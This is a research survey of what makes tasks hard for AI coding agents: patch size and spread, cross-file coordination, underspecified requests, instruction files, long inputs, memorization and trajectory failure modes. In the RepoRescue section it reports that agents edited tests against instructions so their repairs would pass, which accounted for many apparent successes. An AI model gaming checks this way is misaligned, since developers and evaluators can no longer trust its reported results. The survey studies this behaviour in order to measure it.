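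Even in these data, wording appeared to matter more for tasks of middling difficulty. At least one prompt feature was among the five largest influences on 70.3% of predictions near the average, compared with 26.8% for the easiest tenth of tasks and 6.8% for the hardest tenth. This pattern is partly an artifact of the ranking, because a prediction is near the average when the effects of the patch and repository are small or cancel out, and prompt features rank in the top five more easily when those effects are small.

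A more basic problem is that nobody has the reference patch before the work is done. The AUC of 0.846 from patch features measures how well one can predict success when the solution is already known. A developer who has to guess the number of hunks will predict less accurately, and the agent may also find a valid fix with a different shape. The results also come from one model in one framework, mostly on Python projects. An agent that searches differently might have much less trouble with wide repositories.

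### The same pattern in real bug fixes

Real bugs show a similar decline. Huynh and colleagues compared four agent systems on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from SWE-bench, and grouped the tasks by the number of hunks in the human-written fix. XAgent solved 70% of the 190 tasks with one hunk, 51% of the 73 with two, and 44% of the 37 with three. The other systems also did best on single-hunk tasks, and two of them fell to 35% on tasks with three hunks.

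These rates are roughly what we would expect if success on each hunk were independent of the others. If each hunk had a 70% chance of success, the agent would solve 49% of two-hunk tasks and 34% of three-hunk tasks. The actual rate for three hunks is higher, but with only 37 tasks, the difference is about three or four solved tasks.

The number of functions changed had a comparable effect. XAgent solved 67% of the 230 tasks whose fix changed one function and 41% of the 63 whose fix changed two to five. All four systems solved all seven tasks whose fix changed only code outside functions, such as import lines and global variables. Success also fell steadily as the number of changed lines rose. No fix in this set has more than three hunks, so the results don't cover changes in, say, 20 places.

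*MobileDev-Bench* (2026), which uses issues from mobile apps, includes larger patches. The median reference patch was 7 lines long for the tasks that models solved and 106 lines for the tasks they didn't. When a search program selected the relevant files, models solved 14% to 16% of tasks with patches of ten lines or fewer, at most 1.5% of those with 51 to 100 lines, and none with more than 500. Success rates were low even for small patches, so the exact size at which models stopped solving tasks is a poor guide to where stronger agents would fail. Success fell as patches grew, as it did in the results from XAgent.

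This evidence doesn't separate the effect of a change's shape from the effect of how long the task takes a person. Changes with more hunks and more lines generally take people longer, and Huynh and colleagues chose these measures because they reflect human effort. A scattered two-hour task may be harder for an agent than a compact two-hour task, but showing this would require a dataset with both human times and reference patches. Small patches don't guarantee success, since there are some fixes of only a line or two that no agent gets right.

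### Keeping assumptions consistent across files

Ten edits can be easy when they don't depend on one another, such as correcting the same misspelled word in ten files, but they are much harder when each must be consistent with the rest. *RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference by asking agents to repair old software that had stopped working on modern systems.

One study collected 193 Python repositories whose tests passed in their original environment but failed on Python 3.13 with current libraries. The agent received the repository and the failing environment, without a description of the problem, and had to change the source code until the whole test suite passed again. Each of five systems made one attempt at each repository.

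The researchers sorted repairs into four levels by how much coordination they required. L1 repairs replace one piece of syntax with another. L2 repairs adapt the code in a single file to a changed library function. L3 repairs span multiple files, as in a move to version 2 of NumPy, a numerical library. L4 repairs require several interacting parts of the program to change together. The table shows how many of the 116 labeled repositories each system repaired.

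| Level | Repositories | GPT-5.2 in Codex | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | GLM-5 in Claude Code | Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | MiniMax M2.5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| L2 | 60 | 51 | 47 | 54 | 47 | 43 |
| L3 | 38 | 28 | 25 | 35 | 30 | 23 |
| L4 | 14 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

One of the L4 repositories is flexx, a toolkit for building user interfaces in Python. Python had changed the way it handles tasks that run at the same time, so flexx needed a new event loop, the part of the program that schedules such tasks. Its network connection and the bridge that passes messages between Python and JavaScript also needed updating. The systems in Claude Code often got one of these changes right, but one repair broke the bridge, and another kept the bridge working but didn't fix the event loop. GPT-5.2 in Codex changed all three parts consistently.

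Lin and colleagues also read the trajectories for 11 repositories that only GPT-5.2 in Codex had repaired. GPT-5.2 more often made matching edits in several files, while the systems in Claude Code more often undid their work when tests failed partway through. Undoing work this way would be a serious handicap on L4 repairs. A coordinated change can leave the program broken until the last edit is made, so an agent that reverts its edits at the first failure may never finish.

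The gap at L4 is large, but 14 out of 14 overstates what GPT-5.2 in Codex can do. Lin and colleagues assigned levels to successful repairs, so a repository apparently entered the table only if at least one system had repaired it. If so, at least eight of the 14 L4 repositories are in the table only because GPT-5.2 in Codex repaired them, since the Claude Code systems repaired at most six. All five systems failed to repair another 67 repositories, many of which needed the same kind of whole-codebase change.

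The cause of the gap is also unclear. GPT-5.2 ran in Codex and the other four models ran in Claude Code, so either the model or the framework could be responsible. Running GPT-5.2 in Claude Code would help separate the two. The L2 and L3 figures also need caution because they count repairs in which the agent edited the tests against instructions. Removing those edits eliminated 38% to 53% of the Claude Code systems' successes across the benchmark, compared with 4% for GPT-5.2 in Codex. GLM-5's lead at L3 may therefore not reflect better repairs.

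Despite these problems, the L4 results are useful for judging tasks. Four models passed the tests on most L2 and L3 repairs, but almost all failed when the parts had to change together. Lin and colleagues found that repository size explained only part of the difficulty. Codebase size probably matters most when a change affects code throughout the repository.

### Estimating a task before delegating it

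A developer can estimate the shape of many changes with a few minutes of searching. Before changing what a function returns, for example, they can search for every place that calls it. Three calls in one file suggest a compact change, while 40 calls in 15 files suggest a scattered one. The estimate is less reliable for a bug with an unknown cause, because the symptom may be far from the faulty code, as it was in Matplotlib.

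It also matters whether the places being changed depend on one another. Suppose a program stores times in the local time zone and a developer wants to switch to universal time. The code that saves times, the code that compares them and the code that displays them must all switch together, and one missed comparison could produce wrong results without an error message. Adding a missing label to 15 web forms may involve more edits, but the developer can hand over and check each form separately.

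A repository's size hardly changes from task to task, so it can't help a developer who works in only one repository choose between tasks. The developer's own record with the agent in that repository is probably more useful. Success rates vary between projects. Together AI's model, for example, solved 84.4% of the scikit-learn tasks in SWE-bench Verified but 61.9% of the Django tasks. A developer who has seen an agent fail on several changes to one project's build system has good reason to expect trouble with the next one, even without knowing the cause.

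The published percentages depend too much on the model used to serve as forecasts. XAgent scored 67% on changes to one function and 41% on changes to two to five functions while running on Claude Sonnet 4, and a newer model would probably do better on both. Comparing the two scores is more useful than relying on either one. Al-Haque and Johnson suggest that developers look at an agent's results on tasks with a similar structure instead of its overall score. An agent's success rate on single-function fixes probably overstates how well it will do on a change that touches four functions.

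## What the assistant knows: instructions, languages and missing context

An agent can fail at a small change in a small repository because it lacks one piece of information. That information could come from the request, the code the agent reads during the task, what the model learned in training, or what the project's developers know but have never written down.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "add a discount to invoices". The developer doesn't specify whether the discount is a percentage or a fixed sum, so the agent has to guess. The agent edits the invoice module but never opens the report module, which calculates the same totals separately, so the two modules now produce different totals. The project uses a payment library that changed after the model's training ended, and the agent calls a function that no longer exists. The agent also breaks the finance team's rule that nobody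 may alter an invoice after sending it, because the rule isn't written in any file. The call to the missing function causes an error as soon as the code runs, but the other three mistakes can get past the existing tests.

### Requests that leave out details

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much an incomplete request lowers an agent's success. They had GPT-4o shorten the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified so that each kept its technical terms but lost most of its detail, especially code snippets and error messages. Agents worked from the full issue, from the short issue alone, or from the short issue with the option of questioning a simulated user, which was GPT-4o with access to the full issue.

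All six models did worst with the short issue alone, better when they could ask questions, and best with the full issue. When allowed to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing and would say so if asked, which a real user often couldn't do.

The instructions in this experiment required the agents to ask questions. When agents could choose whether to ask, most models seldom did, or asked about complete and incomplete issues at almost the same rate. In a second test, the researchers mixed complete and incomplete issues and told each agent that it could ask if anything was unclear. Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the incomplete issues and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the complete issues. Telling it that questions were critical to success cut these rates to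 18% and 3%. Qwen3-Coder never asked a question under any of the instructions.

More recent models have the same weakness. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 tasks, half in code repositories and half database queries. One such detail was the value a parser should return when it fails. The agent had a tool for asking a person questions, but a language model answered them, supplying a missing detail if the question addressed it. The table gives the results for the repository tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

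| Model | Solved with all details supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Missing details it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The drop is so steep partly because the study includes only tasks that models almost never solved without the missing details, so one unasked question is enough to fail. An agent with a 35% chance of asking about each of four details will ask about all four only 1.5% of the time. With ordinary vague requests, an unasked question matters less because many guesses turn out right. The last column is more useful. It shows that strong models from early 2026 asked about only a quarter to a third of what they needed to know.

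Asking all the questions at the start wouldn't solve the problem. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database but only 11% when it had just the task description. Many gaps become visible only once the work is under way, probably to the person writing the request too.

Asking the user questions also helps when an agent builds an application from scratch. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) started from vague ideas for 341 games, small apps and websites, and found that a round of questions improved both the written requirements and the resulting code. But the models that asked the most effective questions didn't always write the best requirements, so an agent can get the right answer from a user and still fail to use it.

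### Why wording predicts so little

These results don't necessarily conflict with Al-Haque and Johnson's finding that 27 measures of a prompt's language predicted success only slightly better than chance, because linguistic complexity is different from missing information. "Fix the rounding in floatformat" is short and simple but omits which numbers come out wrong. A rambling bug report full of pronouns may include the exact error message and the line that caused it.

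*Ambig-SWE* also tests Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, the model and framework behind Al-Haque and Johnson's data. The model's success rate rose significantly when a simulated user's answers restored some of the missing details. Al-Haque and Johnson's prompts probably had few such gaps, so they differed mostly in style. A developer with little time to improve a request would probably do better to find the error message and state the expected behavior than to polish the wording.

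### Code that the agent never connects to the task

Even a long, careful request can leave out most of the necessary information, which the assistant then has to find in the code. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 100 such tasks, built from enhancement proposals, documents in which an open-source community describes a planned feature and its design before anyone implements it. One proposal was to replace the parser of CPython, the standard version of Python. Such a proposal explains the new design, but the developers still have to work out how it fits with the rest of the program.

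The tasks come from 29 large systems, including CPython, Kubernetes and Apache Kafka, which average 2.4 million lines of code. The average proposal is about 5,000 words long, and the average human implementation changes about 5,500 lines in 65 files. The median implementation is about half as long. The proposals include the names of only 7.3% of the classes that need changing, so the agent has to find most of the relevant places itself.

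The hidden tests check behavior through public interfaces, so a solution with a different internal structure can still pass. To see whether the tests were strict enough, the researchers created 1,688 deliberately wrong solutions. The original tests caught 61% of them, which rose to 96% after the researchers added more tests.

Peng and colleagues tested 28 agents, combining six models with five frameworks (two combinations weren't available), and gave each agent one attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5 did best, solving 14 of 100 tasks with each of two frameworks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source framework. The median agent solved two. Agents often built part of a feature. For example, Opus 5 in Claude Code passed 52.7% of the tests for new behavior.

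The researchers used fixed rules and a language model to analyze the trajectories and divide the blame for each failure among phases of the work. Locating code received the largest share, about a third, and editing received 27%. In nearly all the location failures, the agent changed some of the right modules and missed others, a pattern the researchers call missing cross-module context.

On average, these agents spent 60% of their turns before the first complete solution looking for code. Depending on the agent, they opened between 46% and 86% of the existing files that the human developers had changed. But they edited only 37% to 65% of those files, excluding one agent that often ran out of time, so they must have opened some files without recognizing that the feature affected them. Both ranges are measured against the human solution, so a valid edit in a different place counts as a miss.

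The strongest evidence that missing context causes failures comes from an experiment with three of the agents. The researchers expanded each proposal with a file tree and a specification of the interfaces, meaning the functions and classes that other code can call. They derived both from the human solution.

| Agent | Solved, proposal only | Solved, with file tree and interfaces | New-behavior tests passed, proposal only | Same, with file tree and interfaces |
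|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% | 28.6% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% | 18.3% | 31.6% |

With the added information, even DeepSeek V4 Flash, by far the cheapest of the three models to run, solved more tasks than Opus 5 did without it. Opus 5 also improved with the information, and its average cost stayed at about $15 per task.

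But besides facts about the existing code, the hints gave the agents design decisions about how to divide the feature among files and what each function should accept and return. The experiment therefore shows how much a finished design helps, and a description of the current system might help much less. It also can't separate the effect of the file tree from that of the interfaces. Opus 5 still failed 66 of the 100 tasks with the hints, so a good design leaves a lot of difficult work. For a large feature, a maintainer who lists the affected modules and settles the main interfaces first is probably doing the part that agents do worst.

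### Repository instruction files

Many projects try to write down what their developers know in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the framework gives to the model at the start of each session. The file usually contains an overview of the repository, build and test commands, and style rules.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction files with four agents on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had written such a file. Model-generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the popular repositories and 2% on the others, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. All three differences are small enough to be chance. Costs clearly rose, by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks with generated files and by up to 19% with the developers' files.

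The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used a package tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the higher cost. But the overviews didn't help them find the relevant files any sooner, perhaps because an agent can list a repository's folders in one command.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no clear effect on success either. Claude Code solved 53.3% of attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With only 17 tasks, the study would miss even a 30-percentage-point effect 43% of the time, so these results add little to Gloaguen's.

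The failures that Khatri examined are more informative. In one, the agent's code should have refreshed a login token before it expired, but instead it retried after a failure. In another, the agent built a complete optimization step with a bug. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge of the repository. That seems right for the second case, but the first could also have come from a gap in the request, if it didn't say when to refresh the token. A general guide to the project would not have helped in either case.

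The evidence on whether instruction files save time and tokens is mixed. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that they cut average running time and output tokens by about 20% each. Khatri's data includes a case that suggests how a file can save time. The file for a compiler called opshin included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning in the prompt, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. This is only five tasks, but it suggests that the effect on time and tokens depends on whether a file prevents wasted work or prompts extra work. A warning about slow tests is worth including because an agent would otherwise find out that they are slow only by waiting for them.

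### Supplying code in advance

Giving the agent relevant code at the start has had similar results. In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a search program to pick up to 1,000 lines of code that seemed related to each bug, and put them in the prompt. With Alibaba's Qwen models in a simple framework, this cut reading and searching commands by 18% to 34%. Random code of the same length had no such effect, so the agents were using the content. But on 217 tasks that the researchers hadn't used before, the agents fixed the same share of bugs with and without the extra code.

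The runs also cost 33% to 42% more, because the framework sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. Providers often charge about a tenth of the normal price for text that the model has just processed. At that rate, a 14,000-token package is charged at full price on the first request and costs as much as 1,400 full-price tokens on every later request that includes it. Most of this expense was wasted, since an agent working without the package never looked at 80% of its contents.

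In Peng and colleagues' experiment, extra information raised success by 16 to 22 percentage points. When Yang and colleagues gave agents the exact places to edit on SWE-bench, success rose by only 5.8 points, which could be chance. The results probably differ because of what the agents could find for themselves. A typical SWE-bench fix is in one function, which agents usually find, but they could miss much more when a feature affects 65 files.

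Material from earlier tasks also helps most when it is short and relevant. In *SWE Context Bench* (2026), which includes 376 tasks related to earlier ones, agents did best when given a short summary of the right earlier task. When they had to choose the earlier material themselves, the gains were often small, and irrelevant material could lower success. In *ChainSWE* (2026), agents had to fix up to five related bugs in a row, and keeping the history of previous fixes helped only marginally.

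### Longer inputs

A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can process at once. Windows now reach a million tokens, more than many repositories contain, but models often perform worse well before the window is full. In *LongCodeBench* (2025), Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 29% to 3% as inputs got longer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test of nine models on eight kinds of question about long code. The models' results got substantially worse beyond 32,000 tokens, although their windows ranged from 128,000 to a million tokens.

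Part of the loss comes from the length of the input itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes an experiment that put unrelated essays between the facts of a problem and the question. Two small models could still repeat the facts almost perfectly at most lengths, but they solved far fewer of the problems. A model can apparently find the right lines in a long input and still reason about them less well.

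Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, gave models 64,000 tokens of code, including every file the fix required, and had them write the patch in a single reply. GPT-5-nano solved none of 100 tasks, and a small version of Qwen3-Coder solved 7%. GPT-5-nano had solved 31% when it worked as an agent in small steps. This comparison exaggerates the harm from length, because many of the single replies had wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist, and an agent that makes such a mistake sees an error message and can try again.

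Length seems to affect agents less because they read code in pieces. The average run in Raju and colleagues' data stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. *LoCoBench-Agent* (2025) found that agents' scores hardly changed as tasks grew, and some models improved, which it attributes to how agents compress and manage their history. But its longer tasks also differ in difficulty, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

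Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. The long history might make the model perform worse, or hard tasks might produce both long runs and failures. Yang and colleagues' experiments support the second explanation. They hid all but the ten most recent command outputs from two models, and the models' success rates changed by −0.5 and +2.0 percentage points. If old output were badly hurting performance, removing it should have helped more.

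Most of these models are small or old, so current models are unlikely to fail at the same lengths. A safer conclusion is that pasting a whole codebase into a chat is riskier than letting an agent open the files it needs.

### Languages and specialist fields

Most of the evidence so far comes from Python. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that models are trained on a lot of Python, and that this training may already cover its tools and common libraries. An instruction file might therefore help more with a rare language, but they didn't test this.

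LoLBench has 36 tasks in Java, 25 in Python, 18 in Go and 21 in five other languages, but success rates by language would be hard to interpret because they could easily reflect differences between projects. Eighteen of the Python tasks come from CPython, much of which is written in C, and all four C tasks come from PHP. The low scores on mobile apps in *MobileDev-Bench* are also hard to attribute to language, because those apps differ from the usual Python libraries in many other ways. A fair comparison would need equivalent tasks in several languages, with similar tests and similar amounts of code to read.

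Specialist software requires another kind of knowledge. *AInsteinBench* (2025) takes tasks from six scientific codebases covering quantum chemistry, quantum computing, molecular simulation, fluid dynamics, relativity and the analysis of chemical compounds. Most tasks are real bugs from pull requests. In others, the agent must recreate a component removed from the Einstein Toolkit, a program for simulating relativistic astrophysics, using the documentation and the remaining code.

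In software like this, code can run without an error and still break a law of physics. For example, a simulation of a closed system may slowly gain energy while every number it produces looks plausible. The agents fixed isolated bugs but struggled to preserve such scientific rules and to coordinate changes across files. It is hard to say how much of their difficulty was due to the science, because these projects also combine Python with C, C++ and Fortran, and the bugs often affect several files.

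The researchers also found that many feature requests didn't include the names of the functions that the hidden tests would call. The researchers added the names and expected inputs to the task descriptions, because an agent would have had almost no chance of guessing them, however much science it knew.

### Memorized answers and private code

The correct fix for every SWE-bench task is public. If a model's training data include the repository as it was after the fix, the model may reproduce the answer from memory. Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because, they said, frontier models have memorized many of its problems. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw a possible case of this when Qwen3-Coder, working from shortened issues, sometimes filled in missing details correctly from its own knowledge. Epoch AI's precautions against looking up answers can't remove what a model learned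 in training.

If a model always solves the tasks it has memorized, its score is m + (1 − m)p, where m is the share of tasks it has memorized and p is its success rate on the rest. For example, a model that has memorized 30% of the tasks and solves half of the others scores 65%, but it would score 50% on equally difficult tasks it had never seen. The share m is hard to measure because a correct patch looks much the same whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

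Memorization probably matters most for short fixes. LoLBench's tasks also come from public pull requests, yet the best agents solved only 14% of them. Remembering one changed line can be enough to fix a small bug, but it helps little with a change of 5,500 lines.

A model may know Django's folder structure and conventions from years of public documentation and discussion, even if it has never seen a particular fix. In a company's private repository, it has to learn the structure and conventions by reading.

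The lesser-known repositories in Gloaguen and colleagues' study are the closest comparison here. Generated overviews didn't help more in those repositories than in the popular ones, though we might expect them to if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle. This is weak evidence, because a generated overview contains only what the agent could have read anyway, and the lesser-known repositories are public too.

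A team can test an agent on the team's private code by using issues it has already fixed. For each issue, the team would restore the repository to its state before the fix, delete the later history, and give the agent only the original report. Ten such tasks would give a very rough success rate. They would also show which facts the agent kept missing, and the team could then add those to its requests or instruction file.

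## How failed attempts go wrong

An agent can have all the information it needs and still fail. Its trajectory can often show why, which a success rate doesn't. Mehtiyev and Assunção, who compared the two attempts at Django's floatformat bug, analyzed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents. The agents used eight frameworks and 14 models between them, and nearly all of them attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once. The weakest agent, Claude 3 Opus in the SWE-agent framework, solved 15.1% of the tasks, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.5 in a framework from the company Sonar, solved 79.2%.

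### From reading the issue to submitting a patch

An agent has to understand the request, find the relevant code, plan a change, edit the files, check the result and decide when to stop. The typical mistake differs at each stage.

An agent that misunderstands a request often solves a smaller problem than the one reported. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds stricter tests to SWE-bench tasks and sorts the patches that fail them into six categories, including incomplete fixes. Its example of an incomplete fix comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When a developer defined a special kind of permutation and combined two of them, SymPy returned an ordinary permutation because its code always created the ordinary kind. The correct fix changes every place where this happens, but an agent called Bloop changed only some of them. The original tests check the common ways of creating a permutation, so only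 the new tests exposed the gap. Bloop may have misread the report, or understood it but overlooked some of the places.

Agents building LoLBench's large features had the most trouble finding the relevant code. On small fixes, agents more often find the right file but plan the wrong change.

Editing errors are easier to detect, at least when someone runs the code. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko et al., 2026) describes an attempt to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The patch made the requested change but also inserted a malformed line into an unrelated part of the file, which caused an error as soon as Python tried to load the file. The paper's scoring system, in which a language model reads patches without running them, gave this one 0.943 out of 1.

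When an agent checks its work, it usually runs a script it wrote to reproduce the bug. If the agent has misunderstood the bug, the script probably contains the same misunderstanding, and a wrong patch passes. Agents can also react badly to a correct warning. In RepoRescue, some agents undid half-finished repairs when tests failed partway through.

Some agents stop at the wrong moment. On one Django task, the best agent wrote a correct fix but abandoned it before submitting. Others get stuck in a loop. On an Astropy bug, GPT-4 in SWE-agent edited the code in its first step, then alternated between edits and runtime errors until the attempt ended after 32 steps. Moonshot's Kimi K2, in a framework called CodeSweep, also took 32 steps on this bug but submitted a successful patch. It read the code first, made several failed edits, and eventually got a test to pass.

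### Twelve small bugs that no agent fixed

Of the 500 tasks, 29 were solved by all 19 agents, 55 by none, and the other 416 by some but not all. Twelve of the 55 unsolved tasks look easy. Their reference patches change two to eight lines in a single file, and human annotators estimated that each fix would take less than an hour, and four of them less than 15 minutes.

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these twelve with 25 tasks of similar size that every agent solved. Only five of the 90 features they measured differed significantly, and all five described the tests or the issue text. Testing 90 features at the usual 5% threshold would produce four or five such results by chance. The clearest difference is less likely to be due to chance, since the unsolved tasks averaged 2.42 fail-to-pass tests, compared with 1.24 for the solved ones (p < 0.001). The unsolved issues also included code that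 reproduces the bug more often (67% against 24%), so a lack of detail in the report probably doesn't explain the failures.

The researchers then read the best agents' trajectories on the twelve tasks. In all twelve, the best agent found the file that the human developer had changed, and in ten it edited that file. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the failures to poor judgment about the program's structure. Typically, the agent changed the layer where the symptom appeared, while the reference patch changed the layer that caused it. The other two failures were the abandoned fix and a mistake with commands for the typesetting system TeX.

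The main example, matplotlib-23476, is a bug in the charting library Matplotlib, which stores each figure's resolution in dots per inch (DPI). On a high-density screen, such as that of an M1 Mac, Matplotlib doubles this number and keeps the original in a separate variable. When Python saved a figure to a file, Matplotlib included the doubled number instead of the original. After the figure was loaded again, Matplotlib treated that number as the original and doubled it again. A figure at 200 DPI therefore went to 400, then 800, and so on with each save and reload.

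The best agent took 61 steps. It found the right file and worked out that the DPI was doubling, but then edited four files in the display code to try to prevent the doubling, which high-density screens need. The bug was that the code for saving a figure stored a DPI that made sense only for the screen in use at the time. The human fix adds three lines to that code so that the file contains the original DPI.

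"Wrong layer" describes this failure well, but it fits some of the other nine only loosely. The researchers labeled one of those "wrong control flow". In another, the agent used the issue's proposed fix, whereas the maintainers had redesigned the code. A patch can also differ from the reference patch without being wrong, so the diagnosis depends on whether the tests were fair.

### Faulty tests among the twelve

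At least two of the twelve tasks have questionable tests. In django-16667, a form field for choosing a date crashed if someone submitted an extremely large year. Django already had code that caught other malformed dates and returned a fallback value. Gerek and colleagues examined 15 patches for this task and found that 13 stopped the crash by extending this code to catch the new error. But the hidden test requires the exact text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue, and all 15 patches failed. Mehtiyev and Assunção count this task among the ten failures of judgment, which seems unfair to the agents.

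The other task, django-13794, is less clear. The "add" filter in Django's page templates can join two pieces of text, but it returned an empty result when one piece was "lazy" text, which Django produces only when needed. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that the hidden tests also require Django to add two lazy integers. A patch that repairs only the filter makes the change requested in the issue but fails that test. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe the failure as fixing the symptom instead of the root cause. Both descriptions can be true. A maintainer might well prefer to fix lazy objects in general, since other code could run into the same problem, but the issue didn't request that.

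The other ten tasks may include more cases like these. Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to judge whether each task's tests would reject a reasonable fix. Both models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions had solved. At that rate, about ten of the twelve would have faulty tests. But the rate may not apply to such small fixes. The paper names only these two of the twelve, and the models flagged just 13% of the tasks that annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes.

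Human reviewers have also found many bad tests among hard tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious problems with the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. None of the twelve is among its examples. *PAIChecker* (2026), which looked for mismatches between issues and the human changes that resolved them, found only one task among all 500 whose tests require exact text that the issue doesn't give. These estimates are so far apart that they must partly reflect different definitions of a faulty test.

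The higher number of fail-to-pass tests fits either explanation, since each additional test could check a deeper part of the program or require another detail that the issue doesn't specify. The Matplotlib case still looks like a real mistake, and agents probably do patch symptoms too often. But the count of ten out of twelve is too high, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how common the problem is.

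Researchers can avoid this error by examining the tests before blaming the agent. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the researchers read the official tests when a patch fails them but passes the agent's own reproduction script. In django-14771, Django's development server had to pass certain options on to Python when it restarted. Google's Gemini passed each option as two items, "-X" and "utf8", while the test required the single item "-Xutf8". Python accepts both forms, so the researchers labeled the failure a "strict format mismatch" and didn't count the code as defective.

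### Why failed attempts look both longer and shorter

Majgaonkar and colleagues reported that failed attempts were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção set out to check this result and found the same pattern for each of 19 agents, with failed attempts between 14% and 112% longer than the same agent's successful ones.

The pattern reverses when different agents attempt the same task. Across the 416 tasks with mixed results, successful attempts averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Successful attempts were longer on 263 of these tasks (63%).

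Task difficulty explains how both results can be true. Suppose a careful agent and a hasty agent each attempt 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. The careful agent takes 10% more steps on every task because it does more checks, and it solves more tasks. Suppose also that each agent takes the same number of steps on a task whether it succeeds or fails.

| | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
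| Steps on an easy task | 33 | 30 |
| Steps on a hard task | 66 | 60 |
| Easy tasks solved | 90 | 70 |
| Hard tasks solved | 50 | 10 |
| Average steps, successful attempts | 44.8 | 33.8 |
| Average steps, failed attempts | 60.5 | 52.5 |

The careful agent's failures are 35% longer than its successes, and the hasty agent's are 56% longer. This is only because most failures happen on hard tasks, which take more steps. Comparing the two agents on the same task holds difficulty constant. If their results are independent, the careful agent is the only one to succeed on about 72 of the 200 tasks, and the hasty agent is the only one on about 12. So when exactly one agent succeeds, it is usually the one that took more steps.

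All 19 real agents took more steps on harder tasks, which fits the first half of this explanation. The second half is less certain. Comparing agents on the same task removes the effect of difficulty, but stronger agents may simply happen to take more steps, so the result doesn't show that forcing an agent to continue for longer would help it.

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that nobody should use a run's length alone to detect failure, which is sensible advice for comparing agents. But a developer usually works with one agent on many different tasks, and in that case a run much longer than usual suggests a hard task and a higher risk of failure. That is a reason to review the result more carefully, though it doesn't show whether stopping the run early would have saved anything.

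### Reading before editing, and checking afterwards

An agent's success is more closely related to how it divides its steps between reading, editing and checking. Mehtiyev and Assunção measured three habits and compared them with the share of tasks each agent solved.

Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer, with a correlation of −0.78. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on checks, such as running tests or a reproduction script, solved more, with a correlation of 0.50. ByteDance's Doubao model, running in the Trae framework, was a clear exception, solving 78% of the tasks with only 0.1% of its steps spent on checks.

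These correlations compare 19 agents, many of which use models from different generations. Newer models probably read more before editing and are also better at programming, so the habits may be signs of a strong model more than causes of success. Mehtiyev and Assunção mention a study by Zhi Chen and colleagues in which, across six models, writing their own tests made little difference to whether agents succeeded. Giving the same agent different instructions about when to edit and how much to check would provide better evidence than either study.

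The agents also divided their steps in much the same way whatever the task, although harder tasks took more steps in total. In a closer look at six agents, Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent began every task by editing, while Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands framework made its first edit after about nine or ten steps, however many lines the reference patch had. Stronger agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on checks for small and large patches alike, and weaker agents spent 12% to 19%.

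The size of a fix isn't clear until the agent has read the code, so a fixed opening isn't necessarily a defect. The share of steps spent on checks is a better target for improvement. Once the agent has a patch, the number of changed files is known, so it could test a broad change more thoroughly than a one-line correction.

Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that software could watch an agent's first ten steps and flag attempts in which it starts editing too soon. Their results weaken this idea. If an agent starts every task the same way, its first steps can't distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones, although they can help someone choose between agents.

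### Model and framework

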